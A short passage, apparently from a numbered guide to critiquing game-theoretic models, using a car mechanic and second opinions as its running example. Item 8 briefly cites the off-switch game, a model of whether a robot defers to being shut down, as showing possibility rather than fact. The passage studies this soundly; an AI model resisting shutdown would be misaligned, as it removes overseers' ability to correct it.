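7. **List what has no number.** Ask who moves first, who knows what, how often they meet and who pays for information. Look for matching entries in the payoffs, which is where free asking went unnoticed. A second opinion takes time and money, so fewer than 20% of customers may bother.
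8. **Say whether the model shows that something can happen or that it does, and name an observation that would tell the difference.** The off-switch game shows that a certain kind of robot would defer, and leaves open whether any real system is of that kind. For the mechanic, a researcher could take the same sound car to garages that only diagnose and to garages that also repair, and compare what they recommend.
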